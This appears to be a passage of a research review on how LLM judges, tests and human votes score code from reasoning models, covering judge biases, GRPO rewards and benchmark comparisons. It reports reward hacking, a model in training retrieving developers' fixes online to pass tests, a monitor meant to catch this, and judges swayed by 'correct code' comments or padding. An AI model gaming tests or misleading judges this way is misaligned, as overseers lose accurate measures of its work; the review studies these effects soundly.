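| Comments that describe a different task | 68.8% | 23.5% |
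| Variable names of 24 random letters | 84.3% | 48.2% |
| One unused function | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| Eight unused functions | 89.3% | 53.4% |

Some judges reacted more strongly. Adding the "correct code" comment made Llama 3.1 70B accept 83% of correct Python programs, up from 49%, and 42% of broken ones, up from 17%. Comments about the wrong task lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs by 27 percentage points.

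The strangest result is that Gemini accepted code more often when its variables had random names, even though such names make code harder for people to read. Longer names had a larger effect. Moon and colleagues suggest that Gemini may treat long names as a sign of sophistication.

These judges are now old, and they assessed correctness, so the shifts may differ in size for Gemini 2.5 Flash's helpfulness scores. But helpfulness is vaguer than correctness, so superficial features could affect those scores more.

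### How descriptions of an answer affect a judge

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) changed what the judge was told about the code without changing the code itself. They took pairs of working and broken answers from *CodeJudgeBench* and attached a note to whichever answer came first. Most of the notes also gave a contrasting description of the second answer. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so the note was attached to the working answer half the time.

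The table shows how often two small judges chose the first answer on code generation tasks, averaged over the two orders. A judge that ignored the notes would have the same figure in every row.

| Note about the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 58% | 46% |
| Has a confident, constructive tone | 92% | 55% |
| Is a refined revision of the other answer | 85% | 56% |
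| Follows an expert handbook | 77% | 50% |
| Gives step-by-step reasoning | 71% | 52% |
| Comes from a well-known model | 64% | 47% |
| Comes from the judge's own model family | 59% | 47% |
| Is in a style that 90% of developers preferred | 56% | 43% |
| Has rich formatting and trivia | 52% | 42% |
| Focuses on the final answer | 46% | 47% |
| Comes from a minority group | 45% | 43% |
| Is extended and highly detailed | 29% | 39% |

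The note about tone almost completely determined Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's choices. The model picked the first answer 93% of the time when that answer worked and 92% of the time when it was broken. It also gave the same verdict on a second run 86% of the time, compared with 59% without a note, so anyone who checked only consistency would have thought the model had improved.

Qwen3-4B was a better judge to begin with, and the notes mostly changed which answer it favoured rather than its accuracy. Its accuracy over the two orders was 71.5% without a note and 71.1% when the first answer was described as refined. It gave a usable verdict in only about half the cases, so its figures are less certain.

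Zhao and colleagues also report results for a GPT judge, but its overall change in accuracy is identical to Qwen3-4B's to two decimal places for all 11 notes and all three tasks. Two different models would not produce that by chance, so the data probably contain an error. The match needs an explanation before anyone relies on the GPT results.

DevBench doesn't give its judge such notes, but a model can describe its own work in a comment, and a judge may recognise a style without being told its source.

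The judge in the revised DevBench has also shown this weakness on prose. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o to choose between two answers to a factual question or two short stories. They labelled each text with an invented date or author, then swapped the labels. Both models chose a text more often when it was dated 2025 than when it was dated 1950. Swapping the dates changed how often Gemini chose the first text by 16 percentage points for factual answers and 4 for stories, compared with 30 and 16 points for GPT-4o.

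Authorship labels also changed the judges' choices. Swapping "human" and "LLM" shifted Gemini's choices by 6 points for factual answers and 22 for stories, and GPT-4o's by 4 and 16. When one text had a human or LLM label and the other had an unknown source, the shifts ranged from 3 to 6 points for Gemini and from 4 to 14 for GPT-4o. A label that named an expert shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points. The paper concludes that GPT-4o is the more sensitive judge. This is clearly true for dates, but Gemini had the larger shift in four of the six authorship comparisons. Each experiment used only 100 pairs of texts, so the smallest shifts could be due to chance.

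Neither judge mentioned the labels when explaining its choice. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges. The date labels shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories by 71 points, and it never mentioned them either. On factual questions, two of the six judges often mentioned the dates, but their choices still shifted by more than 30 points. A judge's explanations are therefore a poor way to find out what influenced it.

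### Which remedies work?

Showing a judge each pair of answers in both orders is an easy and effective way to reduce position bias. Norman and colleagues cite a study in which this raised judges' consistency from roughly 60% to 85%. But it cannot correct a judge's preference for a model's style, because the style is the same in either position.

Using several judges had limited benefit in Han and Kim's study. A majority vote of all five judges put 4 of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order, twice as many as the best single judge. When Han and Kim accepted a conclusion only if two judges from different providers reached it, the share of conclusions that matched the voters' preference rose from 80% to 90%. All of this gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes, but pairs of judges that included Luna reached a conclusion in only 8 of 23 comparisons. Combining the two best judges brought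 no improvement because they made the same single mistake.

Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before judging each program. The average shift caused by superficial changes fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points for broken programs, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 for correct ones. The judge's accuracy on unaltered programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%. Removing comments before judging would be a simpler defence against misleading comments, but it would not work for tasks where the answer is itself a comment.

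Moon and colleagues leave open whether a reference answer would make judges more robust. In DevBench, the golden completion could show the judge how much code the task required, which might prevent some of the 12 errors on over-generation. It could also make the judge harsher on unusual idioms. A more detailed rubric could state that documentation tags are optional and that unrequested functions should lose marks.

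Even if both changes worked perfectly, they would address only 31 of the 50 large disagreements. The other 19 involved subtle bugs, and the judge would need better reasoning or test results to find them. Golnari and colleagues could measure each change's effect by rescoring the same 450 completions.

### Would these biases help long, guarded or commented code?

Most of these biases would help it. DevBench's judge gave too much credit for extra helper functions and validation, so a model that guards against every possible input would probably score higher with the judge than with developers. Moon and colleagues' results also suggest that adding a lot of code can help, even if the program never uses it. The effect of a small addition is less predictable. One unused function made Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly more likely to accept correct Python programs, but it made GPT-4o 7 points less likely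 to do so.

Comments can raise or lower a judge's score. Thorough documentation would avoid the penalty that DevBench's judge gave to terse comments, and a confident claim that the code is correct could raise the score further. An inaccurate comment could lower it sharply. These effects should matter mainly in DevBench's documentation tasks, because the prompt otherwise discourages comments.

Length itself probably matters less. Across Norman and colleagues' 21 judges, the correlation between verdicts and the difference in length was at most about 0.01. The "highly detailed" note in Zhao and colleagues' study hurt an answer's chances, but it only described the answer as long and didn't lengthen the code.

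If GPT-5.5 and the Claude models write longer and more defensive code than Mistral Medium 3.5, the judge's errors on over-generation should have raised their scores relative to Mistral's. In that case, these errors cannot explain why the judge ranked those models so far below Mistral.

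## What does reasoning training reward, and what does it ignore?

Reasoning training usually rewards code based only on tests, so a model gets no credit for writing code that is concise, easy to read or suited to the code around it. Developers and LLM judges may both care about these qualities.

### How tests train a model

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes in detail how the model of the same name was trained with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes 16 answers. Software runs the code in each answer against the tests and assigns a reward. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, then adjusts the model to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. Training repeats this for thousands of steps.

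The standard reward, as *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) defines it, is 1 if a program gives the expected output on every test and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek added a second reward for putting the thinking and the answer between the right tags. How strongly GRPO favours an answer depends on its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

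Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, or 0 if the list is empty. One of the 16 programs is a single line, `return max(values, default=0)`. Another copies the list, checks the type of every item, defines a helper function that nothing calls, and then finds the largest number with a loop. These two programs and two others pass, and the remaining 12 fail. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. The one-line program and the padded one get the same advantage, although most developers would much prefer the first.

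If all 16 programs pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the differences between them. The same happens if all 16 fail, which is common on hard problems. One remedy is to reward the share of tests that a program passes. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that this does not reliably beat the all-or-nothing reward, partly because passing more tests is a poor guide to how close a program is to being fully correct. The pass-rate reward also gives no credit for readability.

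Tests can reward some qualities besides correct output. DeepSeek's training data included 17,000 competition problems with hidden tests that also check speed, so a padded program could fail if the padding made it slow. But these problems ask for a complete function or program, with little or no surrounding code to fit in with or duplicate, so relevance in DevBench's sense hardly comes up. Relevance matters more in the other 8,000 coding problems, which are bug fixes from GitHub projects, but their reward also depends only on the tests.

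GRPO can also affect response length for reasons unrelated to the task. The version in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns and Aitchison, 2025) averages each answer's contribution over its tokens. It reinforces each token in a passing answer of 200 tokens a tenth as strongly as it would in an answer of 20, which favours short passing answers. But it also penalises each token less in a long failing answer. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving the quality of generated code, cites research that found that GRPO is biased towards longer responses, especially incorrect ones. Since a reasoning model's response is mostly thinking, the effect on the code itself may be small.

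### How padding can spread without earning a reward

If a habit is unrelated to passing the tests, GRPO will by chance make it more likely in some groups and less likely in others, and these effects should roughly cancel out over many groups. A habit that doesn't help code pass can still spread if it has the same cause as one that does.

Suppose eight of the 16 answers begin by listing edge cases in their thinking, then add guards, which are checks for unusual input. Six of these eight pass, compared with two of the other eight. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so passing answers get an advantage of 1 and failing answers get −1. The average advantage is +0.5 for the answers that list edge cases and −0.5 for the others. Training will therefore make listing edge cases more common, which will lead to more guards, including ones that no test required.

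A model that learns to add an input check because it helps on one problem may also add it on others where it is redundant. Competition programs have to handle whatever input the tests supply, but in a developer's project, another function may already have checked the input, so a second check only adds clutter.

This could explain why a reasoning model might write longer or more defensive code, but it is still a hypothesis. According to Kadam, no one has directly measured whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code. If it does, the extra code could well raise judge scores, given how DevBench's judge treated unneeded code.

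### What models learn from weak tests

Errors in tests do more damage in training than in a benchmark, because the model learns from the test results. Training makes the model more likely to write the kind of broken code that faulty tests accept and less likely to write the sound code that they reject.

Models can also find ways to pass that the test's author never intended. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) studied a model trained to fix real software projects, which could earn its reward by finding the original developers' fix online instead of working out its own. In one analysis, attempts that retrieved a fix this way passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. The researchers had already removed later commits from the projects' histories, but the model could still find fixes elsewhere.

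They then trained a model with a monitor that inspected each attempt's commands, network access and edits, and lowered the reward for suspicious behaviour. The table shows the average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

| Training | Passed without suspicious behaviour | Passed with suspicious behaviour | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 40.2% | 28.6% | 68.8% |
| Tests and monitor | 60.5% | 0.6% | 61.1% |

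The share of apparently honest passes rose by 20 points with the monitor, even though the total pass rate fell, so the total alone would make the monitor look harmful. The true improvement may be somewhat smaller, because the same kind of monitor was used to train the model and to measure the result, and the model may have learned tricks that the monitor misses.

### What each stage of DeepSeek-R1's training changed

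DeepSeek-AI tested its model at five points in development, using both coding tests and benchmarks scored by an LLM judge. The results show how the judge's scores changed while the model was learning from tests.

R1-Zero learned only from rewards for correct answers and the right format, in mathematics, logic and code. It became good at reasoning, but its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore developed R1 through a longer process with three intermediate models, Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. Some stages used fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

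| Model | Latest stage of training | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 50.0% | 1444 | 43.2% | 24.7% | 53.6% |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples | 57.5% | 1534 | 39.6% | 50.1% | 77.0% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 63.5% | 1687 | 44.6% | 55.8% | 73.2% |
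| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 64.6% | 1746 | 45.6% | 62.1% | 75.6% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers and preferences | 65.9% | 2029 | 49.2% | 87.6% | 92.3% |

The first three benchmarks score code by running it. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard, GPT-4 Turbo compares pairs of answers without seeing the model's thinking. The requests in these two benchmarks are general, not specifically about code, so the results can't show whether R1's code became more relevant or helpful.

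Two of the four steps in the table continue training the same model. The other two, Dev1 and Dev3, started again from DeepSeek's base model, so comparing either with the row above it combines the effects of the new examples and the fresh start.

The most informative step is from Dev1 to Dev2, which rewarded correct answers and gave a small reward for keeping the thinking in a single language. All three coding results improved, including LiveCodeBench by 6 points and Codeforces by 153. The judged results were mixed, with AlpacaEval up 5.7 points and ArenaHard down 3.8. DeepSeek concluded that this kind of training had little influence on user-preference benchmarks.

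From Dev3 to R1, the judged results rose by 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on ArenaHard. DeepSeek describes the improvement in coding as marginal, which is fair for LiveCodeBench (1.3 points) but not for Codeforces, where the rating rose by 283, more than it did from Dev1 to Dev2. DeepSeek used rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last 400 of this stage's 1,700 training steps. No results are available from just before those rewards began. But earlier training on checkable answers had barely changed the judged results, so the new rewards are the most likely reason those results jumped.

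The helpfulness reward came from a model that DeepSeek had trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 had chosen the better answer in each pair using ArenaHard's prompt format, in which the judge checks whether answers are "helpful, relevant, and concise". Some of R1's improvement on ArenaHard may therefore come from learning to write answers that this kind of judge rates highly. None of the pairs involved reasoning questions, so they probably taught the reward model little about good code.

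Too much training on the helpfulness reward can make a model worse at coding. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell, so DeepSeek used it only briefly. Rewarding a model for keeping its thinking in one language also slightly lowered a coding score when DeepSeek tested this on a smaller model. That reward made the thinking easier to read but did not apply to the readability of the code.

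R1 is an old model, and newer ones may be trained with quite different rewards. Still, the results fit part of the January DevBench suggestion, because learning from checkable answers improved test performance without a consistent effect on judged quality. They also show why the label "reasoning model" is a poor guide to judge scores. R1 and Dev2 are both reasoning models, but R1 scores 32 points higher on AlpacaEval because of what else it learned.

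### Does learning a judge's preferences improve test results?

In *CodeUltraFeedback*, Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) trained a model on an LLM judge's ratings instead of test results. They collected four answers to each of 10,000 programming requests, drawing on a pool of 14 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated each answer from 1 to 5 on one of five qualities: following instructions, explanation, efficiency, readability or style. They then trained CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to prefer the highest-rated answer to the lowest-rated one. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model.

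The code also became more likely to work. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, Pass@1 rose by a relative 10.5% and Pass@10 by a relative 26.6%. The original model passes about 32% of the problems on the first try, so the rise in Pass@1 is only about three percentage points. But the training never rewarded the model for passing a test, so this is evidence that a model can learn a judge's preferences without its code becoming less correct.

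It's less clear that the preferences caused the improvement. Before DPO, the researchers fine-tuned the model on nearly 100,000 answers from GPT-4, which could have taught it to write more correct code. The table shows how two judges scored each version of the model out of 10, both with GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the reference.

| Version of CodeLlama-7B-Instruct | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
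|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.46 | 4.72 |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers | 5.83 | 5.84 |
| DPO only | 6.79 | 5.08 |
| Fine-tuned, then DPO | 7.08 | 5.85 |

After fine-tuning, DPO added 1.25 points when GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had supplied the preferences, was the judge, but only 0.01 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. DPO seems to have mostly taught the model to match GPT-3.5 Turbo's particular preferences.

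That doesn't necessarily make GPT-4 Turbo the better judge. Two of the researchers rated 100 answers, and on readability they agreed much more closely with GPT-3.5 Turbo. But they counted ratings up to two points apart as agreement, which could hide fairly large differences.

More recently, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) found less consistent results in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*. They trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, using DPO and BoNBoN, a method that teaches a model to imitate the best of several samples. To improve correctness, they ran each model's own answers and paired one that worked with one that failed. They made separate pairs for the five qualities that Weyssow and colleagues used.

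Base models often improved a lot on tests, but from a low starting point. With DPO, the base version of Llama 3 8B rose from 37.2% to 53.0% on HumanEval, while the instruction-tuned version fell from 61.0% to 56.1%. The instruction-tuned version's judged quality still rose from 5.42 to 6.53 out of 10. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's instruction-tuned version already scored 7.59 on judged quality and did not improve.

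The largest relative gain in judged quality was 75%, for the base version of CodeLlama 7B, but its score rose only from 0.48 to 0.84 out of 10. These scores are hard to interpret. The judge's scale starts at 1, so an average below 1 must include zeros, perhaps for empty or unusable answers. CodeLlama-7B-Instruct scored only 0.60 here before training, although GPT-3.5 Turbo had given it between 5 and 6 in the earlier study.

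Access to better examples may have contributed more to the success of Weyssow and colleagues' training than the judge's ratings did. In their study, CodeLlama-7B-Instruct learned from other models' answers, many of them better than its own. When it later learned from its own answers, DPO left its HumanEval+ score at 31.7% and lowered its judged quality.

Sivapiran and Uddin also compared three LLM judges with a human annotator on 200 problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed most closely with the human, with a weighted kappa of 0.64 when ratings up to three points apart counted as agreement, but only 0.38 when the limit was one point. Because there was only one annotator, the comparison can't show how much of the disagreement came from judge error. The study also doesn't report whether training for correctness changed the code's judged quality, or whether training for judged quality changed its correctness,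 so it can't show a trade-off between the two in a single model.

### What happens when a reward combines tests and quality?

The obvious solution is to reward both. Robeyns and Aitchison did this with software that looks for problems such as unused functions, security flaws and missing documentation. It is not an LLM judge, but it measures some of the same things. Their reward was

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × tests passed + 0.5 × quality

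where quality is 1 / (1 + W), and W is a count of the problems found, weighted by severity. The table compares models trained with and without the quality reward, on problems they had not seen in training.

| Model | Quality without | Quality with | Tests passed without | Tests passed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 56.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 60.1% | 60.9% |
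| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 30.5% | 21.7% |

Both measures rose for Qwen and Llama, though Llama's test results barely changed. People who did not know which model wrote the code preferred the version from the quality-trained Qwen in 78.6% of 159 pairs, so the improvement was not just an artefact of the software. Qwen's code was also shorter on average.

OLMo's code became cleaner but less correct, and the formula may explain why. A properly formatted program with no quality problems scores 0.70 even if it fails every test. A program that passes every test but has one medium-severity problem (weight 2.5) scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 / 3.5, or 0.64. A model that rarely solves the task can therefore gain more by writing tidy code that doesn't work.

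The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using preference rewards only for secondary goals and, where possible, giving them only to code that runs correctly. Under this rule, the tidy but broken program would receive no reward for its tidiness, and the one-line function from the first example would receive a higher reward than the padded version.

Rewards from an LLM judge have had mixed results. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 12,000 coding problems with tests, and in some runs added a judge that followed a rubric written for each problem. When the judge scored the whole answer, the model did no better than with tests alone on two of four benchmarks. When the judge scored individual steps of the reasoning, the model did best on three of the four, but its lead over the whole-answer version was at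 most 1.5 points. All four benchmarks measure pass rates, so the results don't show whether the code also became more readable.

The Qwen Team found a more serious problem when it used LLM judges to train a model that builds web pages. When the judges looked at screenshots or source code, the model learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. Such judges had seemed reliable at first because, with a detailed rubric, their ranking of eight models correlated at 0.81 to 0.91 with human rankings.

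The researchers then had software click, scroll and type on each page, and gave the judge a recording of what happened along with the code. Training with this reward improved results on test tasks, and the model's output length stayed stable. So a judge can be good enough to rank finished models and still be a poor source of rewards, because training reinforces whatever the judge overrates over thousands of attempts. The padding in this experiment came from training on a judge's scores rather than on test results.

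Kadam describes similar failures with other automated measures of quality, including models that learned to write trivial code because it contained little to criticise. Kadam also compared techniques for improving quality with simply generating several programs and keeping the one that a ranking formula scored highest. With the same amount of computation, the training methods clearly beat this alternative only on the number of problems reported by their own analysis software. Only 70 of the 628 studies in the review measured any aspect of quality besides the one they targeted.

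## How do reasoning models fare in other comparisons of code quality?

Outside DevBench, researchers have compared reasoning models in two main ways. Some run one model with different amounts of thinking, which keeps almost everything else constant. Others ask people to vote between answers from different models. Votes better reflect what people find useful, but the models being compared also differ in size, age and training.

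### One model with more or less thinking

Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, ran Qwen3-32B on 866 Python tasks, five times each, with thinking on and off. They used the same temperature in both conditions and allowed up to 32,768 tokens, which avoided two of the problems with DevBench's settings.

| Benchmark | Task | Passed, thinking off | Passed, thinking on | Typical thinking tokens |
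|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | Write a function, then a harder one that uses it | 71.1% | 76.5% | 3,318 |
| MBPP Pro | Write a function, then a harder one that uses it | 68.1% | 69.5% | 2,221 |
| BugsInPy | Fix a bug in a real project | 3.5% | 7.9% | 3,469 |

The gain on MBPP Pro could be due to chance. On BugsInPy, the pass rate more than doubled, but that is only about 14 more bugs out of 328. The prompt included the failing test when its source code was available, so the model could sometimes write code to fit that test.

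Much of the thinking may have been unnecessary. Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the first half of each stored thinking text and had it write a new answer with thinking turned off. Its pass rate was not significantly lower than when it received the whole text.

This is close to half of the experiment that would settle the January suggestion. Huang and colleagues measured only whether the code worked, so the experiment still needs an LLM judge. One of their examples shows that long thinking can end in short code. Asked to find the two closest numbers in a list, the model used 7,430 tokens of thinking and then wrote a correct 12-line solution.

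Sonar, which sells the code-analysis program SonarQube, used it to check code that GPT-5 wrote at four reasoning levels for more than 4,400 Java tasks. The pass rate rose from about 75% at the minimal level to 80% at low and 82% at medium, then stayed there at high. The number of issues that SonarQube found per passing task rose 41%, from 3.90 at minimal to 5.50 at high. Issues per line hardly changed, so the increase came mainly from longer programs. The programs grew even between medium and high, where the pass rate did not improve.

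Sonar's results provide some of the direct evidence that Kadam found missing on whether more reasoning leads to longer code. They come from one model, now several generations old. Sonar also has an interest in the result, because it sells static analysis and concludes that teams using GPT-5 need rigorous static analysis.

Sonar also reports that reasoning changes the kinds of bugs in the code. Between minimal and high reasoning, simple control-flow mistakes halved as a share of all bugs, while the share involving several threads nearly doubled. But a fall in one kind of bug raises the shares of the others. If a model made 100 bugs, 10 of them involving threads, and then made 30 fewer of the other kinds, the share involving threads would rise from 10% to 14% with no new threading bugs. The share of bugs in the most severe class fell from about 8% to 3%, which is encouraging but has the same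 limitation.

Static analysis does not measure helpfulness either. It checks code against fixed rules on matters such as complexity and error handling, not against what the developer wanted. In Kadam's own experiments, asking for high-quality code raised the number of issues that analysis software reported but left LLM judges' scores almost unchanged. Asking for a plan before the code also raised the number on all four models tested, which fits Sonar's result. Across 13 current models, however, more capable ones wrote more maintainable code, so the trend Sonar found within GPT-5 may not apply to newer reasoning models.

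The closest parallel to the January suggestion comes from *WebCompass* (2026), a web development benchmark that compared "thinking" and "instruct" versions of models with 30 and 235 billion parameters. When asked to build something new, both thinking versions produced code that ran more reliably than that of their instruct counterparts. The smaller thinking version scored 63.9 for reliability, against 41.8 for its counterpart. But the larger thinking version was notably worse than its counterpart at implementing the requested features.

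*WebCompass* attributes this to long thinking, which puts thousands of tokens between the request and the code. Repeating the request after the thinking would be a simple test of this explanation. Thinking made little difference when the models edited or repaired existing code, which is more like filling a gap.

### Reasoning models led when voters saw the code run

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built *BigCodeArena*, a website where users ask for a program and receive answers from two unnamed models. The site runs both programs, and users can click through the web pages, play the games or edit the code before they vote. It shows the answers only when both are ready, so a slow model is not at a disadvantage.

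The ranking uses 4,731 votes on ten models, all from conversations in which the code ran and the user made at least two requests. Zhuo and colleagues estimated a strength β for each model with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the chance that model i beats model j to

exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini, ranked clearly above the others, including in comparisons limited to programs in the same language or the same kind of environment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, came next.

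This is evidence against the idea that reasoning improves test results but not people's opinions of the code. It doesn't show that reasoning was the cause, though. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, was in the middle tier with GPT-4o and two Gemini models.

Zhuo and colleagues also built an automated version, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged newer models on 600 requests and saw the results of running their code. GPT-5 won by a sizable margin, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 tied for second. A Claude judge might favour Claude models, which makes GPT-5's win more convincing. By contrast, DevBench's January judge ranked Claude Sonnet 4 seventh of nine.

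LLM judges do seem to agree with people more when they see the code's output. Zhuo and colleagues asked 15 models to predict the human votes, choosing between the first answer, the second and a tie. Thirteen were more accurate when they received screenshots or other output. GPT-4o improved from 54.6% to 63.8%. But the best judge was right only 66% of the time.

### Reasoning models also led votes on LMArena

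LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, collects far more votes but shows the answers without running the code. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; first released as *Vibe Checker*) recorded the ratings of 30 models on LMArena's coding leaderboard on 18 September 2025, when it had more than 800,000 votes. Newer models have since replaced most of them, but the list is useful because the paper also tested those models.

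The top five were all reasoning models: Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. These ratings include a correction for style, because voters tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers. Without the correction, Grok 4 replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in the top five, which were still all reasoning models.

DeepSeek's R1 and V3 make for a fairly close comparison because they share a base model. R1 passed 49.2% of the problems in BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, and V3 passed 50.2%. But R1's rating was 27 points higher, so it should win about 54% of votes between the two. This small advantage is in the opposite direction to the January suggestion.

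Six of the nine models in the January DevBench also have LMArena ratings. The judge's ranking of these six tends to reverse the voters' ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.6. The ranking by test results is somewhat closer to the voters' ranking, with a correlation of 0.37. Voters rank Claude 4 Sonnet first of the six and GPT-4o last, and the judge ranks them the other way around.

Six models are far too few for a reliable correlation. The conditions also differed, since LMArena rated the two Claude models with thinking on and its voters compared whole answers in a chat. Still, the votes don't suggest that people rate Claude 4 Sonnet as low as the judge did.

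### The choice of tests changes the answer

In Zhong and colleagues' data, whether reasoning models rank higher with voters than on tests depends on the test. The table shows the ranks of nine reasoning models among the 23 models that have both a vote rating and a result on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems.

| Model | Rank on LiveCodeBench | Rank by votes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 |
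| o4-mini | 2 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 12 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6 | 1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7 | 4 |
| Grok 3 mini | 8 | 14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 8 |

These models' average rank falls from 5.1 on the tests to 7.6 with voters, which seems to support the January suggestion. Some of the fall was likely anyway, because models that hold nearly all the top places have little room to rise.

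The four models that drop sharply are smaller or cheaper ones, while GPT-5 and all three Claude models rise. Contest problems have exact answers that a small model can often reach with enough thinking, but voters may notice weaknesses that thinking does not fix, such as poorer knowledge of software libraries.

On BigCodeBench, by contrast, the 15 reasoning models among the 30 with ratings have the same average rank, 11.0, on the tests and with voters. Individual models' ranks can still differ widely. GPT-5 ranks 23rd on the tests and third with voters, while o4-mini ranks second on the tests and 11th with voters.

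Zhong and colleagues also excluded seven models from the LiveCodeBench comparison because more than 10% of their answers were incomplete, either due to provider errors or because they exceeded 32,768 tokens. Six of the seven were reasoning models. If a limit that large can cause problems, DevBench's 800-token limit is even more suspect.

### Following instructions matters as well as correctness

*SWE-IF* mainly investigates what best predicts people's votes. Zhong and colleagues wrote 30 instructions about how code should look or work, such as keeping lines under a certain length, limiting the number of branches in a function, or following a documentation style. Software can check each one, so no LLM judge is involved. They added as many as five of these to each problem in BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench and tested 31 models.

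They then combined two measures for each model:

score = α × instruction following + (1 − α) × correctness

Correctness is the pass rate on the original problems, and instruction following is the share of tasks on which the model followed a single added instruction. The researchers varied α from 0 to 1 and checked how closely the score matched the LMArena ratings.

A mixture of instruction following and correctness always did best. On BigCodeBench, the best weight on instruction following was 40% when comparing the scores themselves and 70% when comparing only the rankings. Used alone, instruction following predicted the ranking better than correctness on BigCodeBench, by more than 0.1 in rank correlation, while correctness was the better predictor on LiveCodeBench.

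Zhong and colleagues report that the best mixture beats either measure alone by a clear margin in every case. It could not have done worse, because α can be set to 0 or 1 and they chose it using the same models on which they evaluated the mixture. The weights also need careful interpretation because the two measures have different ranges. On BigCodeBench, the models' pass rates span 15 percentage points and their instruction scores span 24, so a weight of 40% gives instruction following about as much influence as correctness.

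Reasoning models were better at following these instructions, which suggests that reasoning doesn't improve correctness at the expense of everything else. On BigCodeBench, they followed a single instruction 81% of the time on average, compared with 74% for the other models. Many of the others are older or smaller, which probably accounts for part of the difference, but R1 also did better than V3, by 74% to 68%.

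However, models can follow explicit rules more easily than they can guess what is preferred. DevBench's prompt doesn't specify how much code to write or which conventions to follow, so the model has to infer both from the surrounding code.

### Short completions and whole programs

Votes on code completion are much scarcer. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,604 of them through an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, which showed 1,642 developers two completions at a time. Developers pressed one key to accept the top completion or another to accept the bottom one. They typically decided in seven seconds, before they could run anything.

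None of the ten models was a reasoning model, so the ranking doesn't show how developers would rate one. Including one fairly would be hard because developers were less likely to accept either suggestion when they had to wait. The researchers cut the typical delay from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. At 100 tokens per second, Qwen3-32B would take 22 seconds to generate the 2,221 thinking tokens it typically used on MBPP Pro.

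The results are still useful, because they show that votes and tests can disagree without any reasoning models. The developers' ranking had rank correlations of between −0.15 and 0.10 with three test-based benchmarks. Reasoning is therefore not needed to produce a gap like DevBench's. (The tests used different tasks from the votes, though, so they didn't score the same completions as DevBench does.)

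Developers' preferences between models also changed little with the programming language. Chi and colleagues found that only 6.7% of the win rates between models changed substantially from Python to all other languages, while 31.1% did from web and server code to algorithm problems. Developers' preferences are therefore unlikely to explain why DevBench's judge scored DeepSeek V4 Pro so much higher in C++ than in JavaScript.

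A model can lose many points on code completion for reasons that have little to do with its programming ability, such as failing to stop in the right place. Chi and colleagues tested chat models on filling gaps in code and found that most errors were formatting problems or duplicated code, while few were mistakes in logic. Letting the models repeat some of the surrounding code and then removing the overlap automatically raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate from 56.1% to 73.0% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7.4% to 49%.

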